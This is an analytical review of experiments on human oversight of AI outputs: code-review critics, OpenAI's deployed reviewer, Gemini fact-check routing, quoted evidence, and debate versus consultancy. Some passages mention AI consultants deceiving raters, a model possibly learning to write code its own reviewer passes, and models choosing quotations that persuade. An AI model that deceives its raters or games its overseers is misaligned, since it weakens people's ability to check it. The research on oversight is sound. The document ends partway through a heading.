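*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 29 developers, nearly all of them working professionals. The researchers planted 48 issues, from duplicated code and wrong documentation to logic errors, in twelve small Java and Python programs. The developers did some reviews from scratch and started others from a review written by GPT-4. For a third set, they started from reviews that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written these themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase them, but told the developers that an AI system had generated them. The study compared 24 reviews of each kind.

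| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported, mean | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review, median | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence from 1 to 5, mean | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who were given GPT-4's review of the code reported more issues than developers without one, but found no more of the planted issues. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised. GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers added few others. They mostly looked at the lines the review had commented on, whereas developers without a review spread their attention over more of the code. In one number-conversion program, a planted bug used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. GPT-4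 missed it, although two outside developers had rated it severe. The outside developers rated the extra issues GPT-4 raised as less severe, on average, than the planted ones.

The critics may explain much of the difference between this result and OpenAI's. GPT-4 received only a short instruction to review the program and missed more than half of the planted issues, while OpenAI had trained CriticGPT to find bugs that other models missed. The third condition suggests that developers will accept a much better review when they get one. Even then they saved no time, because they still had to check each comment against the code. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect some effects.

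One recommendation is to show developers the AI's review only after they have finished inspecting the code alone, but they may not like that. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers tried one tool that showed an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. Overall they preferred the first, though it depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment tested which tool developers preferred and did not establish which one helped them find more errors.

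A more recent experiment used people who rate data for a living. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time as annotators, and gave them exam questions in mathematics and English that were too hard for most of them. The raters judged a pair of answers from one of two Qwen2.5 models, or critiques that the model had written of such answers, or critiques of those critiques, and then gave their own answer to the question. The idea was that each further level would be easier to judge than the one before. Every test had 64 questions, so the reported percentages convert to these numbers of correct answers:

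| Test and model | Raters alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7-billion-parameter model | 28 | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| Mathematics, 72-billion-parameter model | 28 | 44 | 45 | 42 |
| English, 7-billion-parameter model | 22 | 38 | 43 | 41 |
| English, 72-billion-parameter model | 22 | 43 | 41 | 46 |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. When critiques were added, scores rose by one, two and five questions in three of the four tests and fell by two in the fourth. Overall, the total rose from 159 to 165 out of 256, which is too small a difference to show that the critiques helped. The researchers also left out every question that the model always or never got right, so the results do not carry over to an ordinary mix of easy and hard questions.

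In the same study, critiques written by people gave larger gains. On a different set of mathematics questions, raters who judged other people's answers were right 82.5% of the time, while those who judged critiques of such answers were right 90.6% of the time. Wen and colleagues also found that the AI models they tested were generally poor at criticising critiques without human involvement. The weak result with AI critiques may therefore be due more to these particular models, which are well behind current ones, than to the format.

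### Why OpenAI chose a quieter critic for daily use

By late 2025 OpenAI had a successor to CriticGPT in everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a code reviewer that the company trained as part of its GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max models. The reviewer comments on pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Unlike CriticGPT, which saw only a question and an answer, it can read the whole codebase and run code. In the team's tests, this wider access led it to find more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. In October 2025 it was handling over 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

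OpenAI deliberately made it miss more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. In slightly different notation, the team's aim is to maximise this sum for each comment:

$$qS - V - (1-q)F$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the comment is right, $S$ the loss that a right comment prevents, $V$ the effort of having a person check it, and $F$ the harm that a false alarm does. Suppose a real bug would take an hour to repair later, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does harm equal to another ten minutes of work. A comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 29% chance of being right. If the flaw would take only five minutes to repair later, the comment is not worth making even when it is certainly right, because checking it takes longer than the repair would. A correct comment about a typo in someone's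 private notebook can therefore have negative value.

The balance between missed mistakes and false alarms is different for automatic checks during model training, where Trębacz and colleagues accept a checker that raises too many alarms because the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible. A human rater with a critic is somewhere between the two situations. Developers want thorough ratings, as they do for any training signal, but the rater has to spend time on every comment and may believe a false one.

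Responses to the reviewer's comments give some evidence of its precision. Inside OpenAI, 52.7% of the comments led to code changes, and over 80% of reactions to comments were positive. Comments on code that Codex had written entirely by itself led to changes 46% of the time, compared with 53% for code written by people, which OpenAI regards as similar. The comparison matters because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it could learn to produce code that its own review lets through. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code.

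A change to the code is only a rough sign that the comment was right. Authors may follow a mistaken comment because that is quicker than arguing with it, or put off acting on a correct one. The figure also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI says that fewer accepted changes have needed a later bug fix, which would be evidence about missed bugs, but it gives no numbers.

Results from elsewhere are less favourable. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions from people. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 52.7%, because adopting suggested code is a stricter test than making some change after a comment. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026)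 cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but also complained of faulty and irrelevant ones and took longer on average to close each request. In a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), those who used AI for reviews had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code. People with the heaviest workload may be the most likely to use AI, so the survey does not rule out that the tools save time.

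### Checking the critique

Experience with the deployed reviewer suggests that even experts can find a specific critique hard to check. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz reports that OpenAI hired very experienced software engineers to judge the reviewer's comments, and that they found it very hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. Several times, Trębacz thought a comment on her own old code was wrong and discovered it was right only after an hour of close work. A paid rater with twenty minutes and no prior knowledge of the code would presumably have rejected the comment.

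Some experts now also use AI to check critiques. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of research papers written by models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. Several were impressed that the AI had opened the papers' code and found errors there, and one thought no human reviewer would have done so. One of these errors, if real, meant that the paper's core data were wrong. Another scientist confirmed a complaint by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, check it. A third wrote that the AI "seems to be correct" but could not be certain without reading all of the code. A second AI system may well catch a false critique, but the human judgment then depends on two systems that could make the same mistake.

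The opposite danger is that raters take the absence of a critique as approval. Trębacz says that people at OpenAI have started to rely on the reviewer in this way and might assume that code is safe to release once it passes review. This problem is harder to measure than false claims. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human judgments on AI critiques of what AI agents did, includes only records where an AI judge flagged at least one error, because searching the other records for errors would have been much more work for the annotators.

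## Should the rater see evidence, reasoning or a verdict?

A critique gives the rater a conclusion about a flaw. An AI fact-checker also produces the material behind its conclusions, such as search results and quotations from web pages, and a designer can show raters all or only part of this. In the Google DeepMind study of Gemini answers, Jain and colleagues tested this choice by giving different groups of raters different parts of the same AI-written fact-checks.

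The fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web until it had enough material, and selected the most relevant quotations. For each claim, it explained what the quotations implied and gave a verdict. It then gave a verdict on the whole sentence. In an example about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, the fact-check quotes the daily requirement for adults (40 milligrams) from one website and the content of 100 grams of strawberries (58.8 milligrams) from another. It concludes that strawberries are a good source of the vitamin. A rater who sees only the two quotations can reach that conclusion, or reject it, without knowing what the model decided.

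The arrangement resembles sandwiching. Bridgers explained in her 2024 talk on the project that the recruited raters were weaker fact-checkers than the AI model, which was weaker than experts.

### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

The team first checked whether people were still useful for this task. The AI rater matched the reference label on 87.7% of the full set of 1,918 sentences. In the first wave of the study, 475 people recruited on Prolific rated the same sentences without assistance, giving about 5.5 ratings per sentence. Their majority vote matched the reference label on 80.6% of the sentences. The study counted a rating as wrong if the person gave up, whereas the AI rater always gave an answer.

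People could still help because the AI rater made many of its mistakes on sentences where it was unsure. Its confidence is the share of usable results that agreed with the majority, and on average about 33 of the 50 results per sentence were usable. The team set the confidence threshold for keeping the AI rating at 0.62. If 21 of 33 usable results rate a sentence as accurate, the confidence is 0.64 and the AI rating stands, but if only 20 do, it is 0.61 and people rate the sentence.

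This rule sent 280 sentences, or 15% of the set, to people. The reported percentages are enough to rebuild the result:

| Sentences | Number | Who rates them | Accuracy | Correct ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | AI rater | 92.4% | 1,513 |
| Confidence of 0.62 or less | 280 | People, majority vote | 71.3% | 200 |
| All | 1,918 | | 89.3% | 1,713 |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI rater was right only 60.5% of the time, or on about 169 of them. If $s$ is the share of sentences sent to people, $h$ the accuracy of people on those sentences and $a$ the accuracy of the AI rater on them, routing changes overall accuracy by

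$$s(h - a) = 0.146 \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

This is the difference between 87.7% and 89.3%. People's accuracy also fell on the uncertain sentences, but much less than the AI rater's. Routing therefore needs a confidence measure that drops when the AI is likely to be wrong, and human raters who do not make all the same mistakes as the AI. Other rating tasks may not meet these conditions.

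Jain and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.62 because it was among those that worked best on these same sentences, and they call the lack of separate data for setting it a key limitation. The 89.3% may therefore be somewhat too high for new material. Still, routing beat the AI rater over a range of thresholds below 0.74, and 0.62 worked again when people rated the sentences afresh in a later wave. The gain therefore did not depend on one lucky set of human ratings, although the later wave used the same sentences and AI ratings.

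### Ten versions of the screen

Once an AI rater handles the sentences it is confident about, people receive only the difficult ones. On the 280 sentences, the assistant's verdict was right less often than raters working alone, so it was unclear whether the assistant could help. For the second wave, the team ran ten experiments in parallel, with about 72 people in each and no one in more than one. One group worked without assistance. Eight groups saw different parts of the fact-check: search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and the confidence level. The tenth saw two complete fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate.

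There were too few ratings per sentence for majority votes to help, so the results are averages of individual ratings. These are the main ones for the 280 uncertain sentences:

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
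| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. The 71.3% in the first row is an average of individual ratings on the sentences the AI got right, and it matches the first wave's majority-vote figure only by coincidence.

The paper gives two values for the unaided baseline, 67.3% in its appendix and 69.3% in a chart. The split figures support the appendix, because the AI verdict was right on 60.5% of these sentences and

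$$0.605 \times 71.3\% + 0.395 \times 61.5\% \approx 67.4\%$$

On this baseline, the quotations improved accuracy by six points. On the other, the gain would be only four.

Showing raters quotations without a verdict was the only form of assistance that significantly raised their overall accuracy. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because some wrong verdicts came with sound quotations.

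Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts did better still where the AI was right, but much worse where it was wrong. They gained about 15 points on the sentences it got right and lost about 16 on those it got wrong. By the break-even formula, such an assistant must be right on about 53% of sentences to improve overall accuracy. This one was right on 60.5%, and overall accuracy rose by two or three points, which was not statistically significant. Raters who also saw the AI's confidence level scored 84% where it was right, but again did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong.

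This happened even though the team had warned the raters repeatedly. The tutorial said that the assistant was still learning and could make mistakes. On the screen, a notice above the fact-check advised caution, the verdict was labelled "could be incorrect", and another note warned that even the quotations might be untrustworthy or irrelevant. The confidence level also came with an explanation of the percentage.

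The results for verdicts without reasoning are less clear. A verdict with a confidence level led to significant over-reliance, but a verdict alone did not, and neither did reasoning without a verdict. However, the largest drop among the versions without a significant effect was almost as big as the significant one, so the experiment doesn't show that a verdict alone is safe.

Search results alone made almost no difference, perhaps because unaided raters could already search the web. Selected quotations may have helped because they spared raters the slow work of finding the relevant passage. Every version of the assistant slowed raters down. Search results took the longest to work through, but raters with quotations also spent much longer on each sentence than unaided raters did.

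The size of the benefit from quotations remains uncertain. The comparison with unaided raters had a p-value of 0.023, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it was one of nine comparisons with the same baseline. A standard correction for nine tests would require a value below about 0.006. The quotations group also did not score significantly higher overall than most of the other assisted groups. The evidence that reasoning with verdicts misled people is stronger, with p-values below 0.001.

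Better pay did not remove the over-reliance either. In three further groups, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Those who saw quotations, reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on those sentences from 61.4% to 67.1%. As a result, the advantage of quotations over no assistance shrank to 3.5 points (72.4% against 68.9%), which was not statistically significant. The team ran the assisted bonus groups a week after the unaided one, so this comparison is also less well controlled than the main experiment. Still, it suggests that the assistant helped less when raters were trying harder.

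### How much of the 91.3% is due to the evidence?

The study's highest accuracy is 91.3%, which the paper presents as the result of combining routing with evidence. It comes from an additional round in which 264 people saw search results and quotations, this time with enough ratings for majority votes. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 84.5%. The majority votes were therefore right on about 237 sentences, compared with 200 for unaided majority votes in the first wave. Adding the AI rater's 1,513 correct ratings gives 91.2%, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding.

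Jain and colleagues compare this with the 89.3% from the first wave and find a statistically significant two-point difference. But the raters in the two rounds differed in more than the assistance they received. All earlier participants could join the additional round, so many of its raters may have had practice, and people who were good at the task may have been more willing to return. The additional round had no unaided group for comparison, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may partly explain the high accuracy.

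The second wave gives a fairer estimate, because its groups worked at the same time. An improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% on 280 sentences is about 17 more correct ratings, or 0.9 points on the full set of 1,918, which is less than half of the apparent gain.

The third wave was larger and did include a simultaneous unaided group. It consisted of four experiments on the full set of sentences, with about 470 people in each. By then many people in the pool had practised on this task or on similar fact-checking tasks from other teams. With the same threshold of 0.62 and majority votes, the overall results were:

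| Round | What raters saw | Accuracy after routing |
|---|---|---|
| First wave | No assistance | 89.3% |
| Additional round | Search results and quotations | 91.3% |
| Third wave | No assistance | 90.3% |
| Third wave | Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Third wave | Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Third wave | All of these and the confidence level | 88.9% |

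Practised raters without assistance came within a percentage point of the 91.3%, although the third wave collected only about 3.6 ratings per sentence, which gave each majority vote fewer ratings to combine. The quotations no longer gave a significant advantage. On the 280 uncertain sentences, showing raters the complete fact-check with its confidence level significantly reduced individual accuracy, from 74.1% to 70.0%.

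The break-even formula suggests why the same assistant could become harmful. As raters improve, a correct verdict has fewer errors to fix and a wrong verdict has more right answers to spoil. The assistant therefore has to be right more often to be worth showing, but its accuracy had not changed. People in every condition were still more accurate than the AI rater on these sentences, which is why routing improved on the AI rater's 87.7%.

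Individual ratings are a better guide than majority votes to how much the raters learned. Unaided individual ratings on the full set improved by 7.6 points between the first wave and the third. Majority votes reached 85.8% in the third wave, but the paper gives both 80.6% and 84.7% for the first, so they improved by either about five points or about one. The number of votes per sentence also differed between the waves.

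The team also tried matching the assistance to the AI's confidence, with quotations for the most uncertain sentences and fuller fact-checks for those in the middle. Some of the fuller versions helped raters more than quotations did on sentences where the AI was confident. But the AI alone still rated those sentences better than assisted people did, so the mixture did not improve the final result. Routing and screen design have to be tested together mainly because a display that looks best on the full set may do so because of sentences that no person would need to rate once routing is in place.

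### Explanations are faster than sources, and more dangerous when wrong

An earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), found a similar pattern with a much older assistant, GPT-3.5. Eighty people recruited on Prolific judged whether claims were true. The claims came from a game in which players wrote statements based on Wikipedia to fool other players. One group saw only the claims. Other groups also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation written by GPT-3.5, or both. The explanation drew on the same paragraphs and included a true-or-false verdict.

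Raters without help were right 59% of the time. Explanations raised this to 74% and paragraphs to 73%, but raters with explanations needed only about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. On the averages alone, a developer would choose the explanations. The results look different when split by whether the explanation's verdict was right:

| What raters saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Minutes per claim |
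|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Compared with the paragraphs, the explanations gained eight points where they were right and lost 19 where they were wrong. They therefore had to be right on more than about 70% of claims to produce the higher average. GPT-3.5 was right on 78%, so the two averages were close. If the gains and losses were the same on a set where the assistant was right only 60% of the time, as on the uncertain Gemini sentences, paragraphs would be clearly better.

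Raters who saw the paragraphs along with the explanation still relied on it too much. Their accuracy when the explanation was wrong rose from 35% to 43%, which was not a significant difference, and they no longer saved time. The team also showed a fifth group explanations for both sides, which reduced over-reliance but helped less where the single explanation had been right. With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences between these designs.

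Raters who correctly rejected a wrong explanation often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, one claim stated that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled the claim false, but its explanation gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York, which supported the claim. A rater could catch that error without knowing anything about Hughes. About 41% of the correct rejections in the explanation group relied on this kind of contradiction, so a wrong but coherent explanation would have been harder to catch.

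Sources help raters only if the search finds the right ones. The ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. When some was missing, raters did worse with any form of help, including evidence shown without a verdict, and the accuracy of the explanations fell from 80.4% to 67.6%.

The benefit of sources also looks larger in this experiment than in the Gemini study, probably in large part because the baselines differ. Si and colleagues compared showing the paragraphs with showing the claim alone, so the 14-point gain includes the advantage of having any information at all. In the Gemini study, the unaided raters could already search the web, and only the selected quotations gave a measurable benefit beyond that, while a list of search results did not.

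### Adding sources to a verdict

Many assistants show a verdict by default, and a designer may only be able to choose what appears next to it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested different additions to an AI's answer with 308 American adults on Prolific. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The participants were ordinary users, but their task is close to rating a claim. An AI system called "Theta" always gave an answer, sometimes with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The researchers had generated the text in advance with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and got the links from the search assistant Perplexity.

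Theta was right on half of the questions. Participants' accuracy was:

| Shown with the answer | Answer right | Answer wrong | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them follow it more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. Showing both removed most of the protection that sources gave against wrong answers. The scores in the third column are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong without help, so Theta's wrong answers often agreed with what people already believed. The averages depend on Theta being right half of the time. With an assistant that was right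 on 90% of questions, showing an explanation and sources together would do best on the same figures.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were still right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question. People decided for themselves whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful participants were more likely to do so.

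Unread sources can also increase trust. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation, participants' confidence in their own answer was 5.4 on a seven-point scale if there were links beneath Theta's answer and 4.9 if there were none. Some participants wrote that sources made an answer seem more credible or that missing sources were a warning sign. How a tool presents evidence therefore matters. The Gemini raters saw the selected quotations on the screen, whereas Theta's users had to click on a link and search the page for the relevant passage.

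Contradictions helped participants here too. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contained one. The wrong answer about Brazil gave its population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which is about half, not two thirds. Participants were right 30.3% of the time when the wrong explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it did not. The size of this effect is uncertain because the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues also point out that contradictions are easy to notice in a short paragraph but may go unnoticed in long or technical text. A more capable assistant would presumably contradict itself less often, so raters would have fewer clues when it is wrong.

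### Quotations that support an answer without proving it

Developers were already giving raters quoted sources some years before these experiments. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to browse the web, save quotations and answer questions with references to them. People then compared pairs of answers, and the team trained a reward model on their preferences. Raters judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, which the team considered easier and less subjective than researching whether the claim was true. Each comparison still took about ten minutes, because raters had to assess the trustworthiness of each source and the support for each claim. Two raters agreed about 73% of the time.

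*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that made the raters' work more specific. The system could quote only text that appeared word for word in a source, and raters saw the quotation next to the answer. They judged separately whether the answer was a plausible reply to the question and whether the quotation was enough to show that all of it was true. One answer said that strawberries have their seeds on the outside because they are the only fruit that does. Raters marked it as supported, since the quoted web page made the same claim, but not as plausible.

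On a selection of ordinary factual questions, GopherCite's answers met both standards 80% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, its answers were still rated highly for support but were rarely true by the benchmark's definition. A genuine quotation can come from a mistaken or fictional source, or be taken out of context. Nakano and colleagues had seen the same problem with WebGPT. When asked whether a person who dreams of something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

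Training on such ratings can make the problem worse, because it rewards a model for references that raters find convincing. The model then has an incentive to choose quotations that favour its answer and leave out those that don't. Hiding the verdict, as in the Gemini result, does not make the selection of quotations neutral. Raters saw quotations from a fact-check that had reached the model's majority verdict, and the team had picked that fact-check with a reward model trained on human preferences. The selection did not measurably mislead raters with this model, but a model that had learned to select evidence more persuasively might mislead them even if they never saw a verdict. The WebGPT and GopherCite papers both proposed debate as a possible remedy, so that a second model could look for the evidence that the first had left out.

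## Do opposing arguments, smaller questions or checklists help?

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to the same question, each can attack the other's case, and the rater decides which answer is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single system argues for one answer while the rater asks it questions. In most experiments, they assign the consultant's answer at random, so it is wrong half the time and a rater who always agrees does no better than guessing.

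Other designs split the judgment into smaller ones. A developer can divide a long task into parts that a rater checks one at a time, or have a model turn an instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Like debate, these designs give the rater no single verdict to accept, but the rater still depends on the developer's choice of parts or the model's choice of questions.

### Early tests, with people writing the arguments

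For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question about a story, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a wrong one, each quoting short extracts as support. 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could always open the story. In some rounds they also saw the extracts, and in others they saw the extracts and both arguments.

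The extracts raised accuracy, but adding the arguments did not raise it further. The median time per question fell from 69 seconds to 54 with the extracts alone, and to 57 with the arguments added. A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

The writers had worked independently, so neither argument replied to the other. The same group therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Sixteen raters, selected for doing well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgment. They chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time with the extracts alone and 72.2% when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. Stronger incentives to abstain when unsure lowered both figures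 but did not make the arguments useful.

### Debaters who know the story and raters who don't

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the same kind of story but did not let the raters read it. Nineteen people, most of them students from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and raters. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including 250 characters of quotation that the software certified as word for word. After each round the rater gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The rater's score, which affected a leaderboard but not their pay, was

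$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the final probability they gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times they asked for another round. A rater who gives the right answer 90% after two extra rounds scores about −0.25, and one who gives the wrong answer 90% scores about −3.4.

Raters were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived raters 40% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. The comparison is imperfect because the team started collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy condition only in June, and the participants changed over those months.

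When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy (78% accuracy against 80%). GPT-4 repeated its own quotations and was bad at deceiving raters. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one.

The scores are less encouraging than the accuracies. A rater who says 50% at the start and stops gets −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, so raters in those three would have scored better on average by saying 50% and stopping. They were right 74% to 80% of the time, but confident mistakes and the penalty for extra rounds outweighed that benefit.

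A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a clear benefit from AI debaters. The debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive one. The 21 raters had passed a selection test and practised for five weeks. They were right 60% of the time with only the question and the two answers, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Hearing from a source with access to the story therefore raised accuracy by about 18 points, and adding an opponent raised it by another ten. Raters who could question the debaters did no better than those who read a finished transcript.

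Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, using other AI models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The original debate proposal predicted this, since a skilled debater gains more from arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. However, the debaters were based on models already trained to be honest, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result would hold for a deceptive model.

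### What verified quotations contribute

If a debater invents a scene and the opponent denies it, a rater who has not read the story has to guess which of them is lying. In their experiment, Khan and colleagues used software to compare each quotation with the story and mark exact matches as verified. They told raters to trust only those quotations, so raters did not have to take either debater's word for what the text said.

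Verifying a quotation does not show whether it is representative. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of human consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the rater had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence.

Khan and colleagues tested quotations and arguments separately, but only with an AI judge. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily without quotations. It was most accurate with quotations alone, and less accurate when arguments were added. The Gemini fact-checking study found a similar pattern in people, who did best with selected quotations and no verdict. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments because they considered them more natural for human readers.

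The positive results may depend on hiding the story from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate can win such tests by showing the judge evidence from the passage, and that later work in mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains over consultancy. This also helps explain the early failures. Parrish and colleagues' raters could open the story and already had the best extracts, so an argument could add only an interpretation. Ordinary rating falls between these extremes, because the rater can see the whole output but may lack the knowledge to judge it. There is also often no single text that software could check a quotation against. Khan and colleagues expect debates in other fields to need other tools, such as simulators or experimental data, and note that some of a model's knowledge may be impossible to cite.

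### Claims on which raters already have a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which raters already had opinions, rather than on science-fiction stories they hadn't read. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o argued from scientific sources, either as two debaters or as one consultant, over three rounds in which the rater could ask questions. Debate raised raters' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

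Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. The paper's summary gives improvements of 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics, but these are the gaps between debate and consultancy. The gaps differ because consultancy lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views by 7.5 points and raised that of sceptics by five.

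Consultancy's flat average also hides two large effects, which the paper's detailed results make it possible to separate:

| Sessions | Number | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |

A consultant that was right raised raters' accuracy by 22 points and one that was wrong lowered it by more than 23, so the consultant had to be right about 52% of the time to help. If raters behaved the same way with a more reliable consultant, consultancy would outperform debate when the consultant was right on more than about 70% of claims. With a consultant that was right on 80%, raters' accuracy would be roughly 75%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes a related criticism, that forcing a consultant to defend an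 answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak.

The harsh comparison can be defended, though. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model has learned to argue for whatever it has said. On questions that no human can check, a developer may not know whether the model is right 80% of the time or 50%. Debate protects the rater against that uncertainty, but on these figures it lowers accuracy by several points when the model is reliable.

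Raters cannot count on noticing when a single AI advocate is wrong. In the persuasion experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI systems were equally persuasive when arguing for truths and falsehoods if the person started with little confidence. False arguments were relatively less persuasive only with people who were already confident of the truth. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence before the conversation were incorrect.

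### When the rater can also ask the model what it thinks

In the experiments above, nobody told the raters which answer the AI system preferred. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested the more ordinary situation in which people can ask the AI. Their 192 participants, recruited on Prolific, each answered four hard questions on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the grammar of Lojban. They could chat with an OpenAI model from 2023 that was right on three of the four. Half first read model-written arguments for both answers.

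The participants were right 73% of the time with the opposing arguments and 69% without them, but the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 75%. The arguments did make people move less towards the model's answer. Participants who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overall, these participants' stated probabilities were slightly less accurate. Si and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they showed raters GPT-3.5's explanations for both sides. In the Gemini study, two opposing fact-checks did not significantly raise overall accuracy either.

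### A 2026 test with no hidden text

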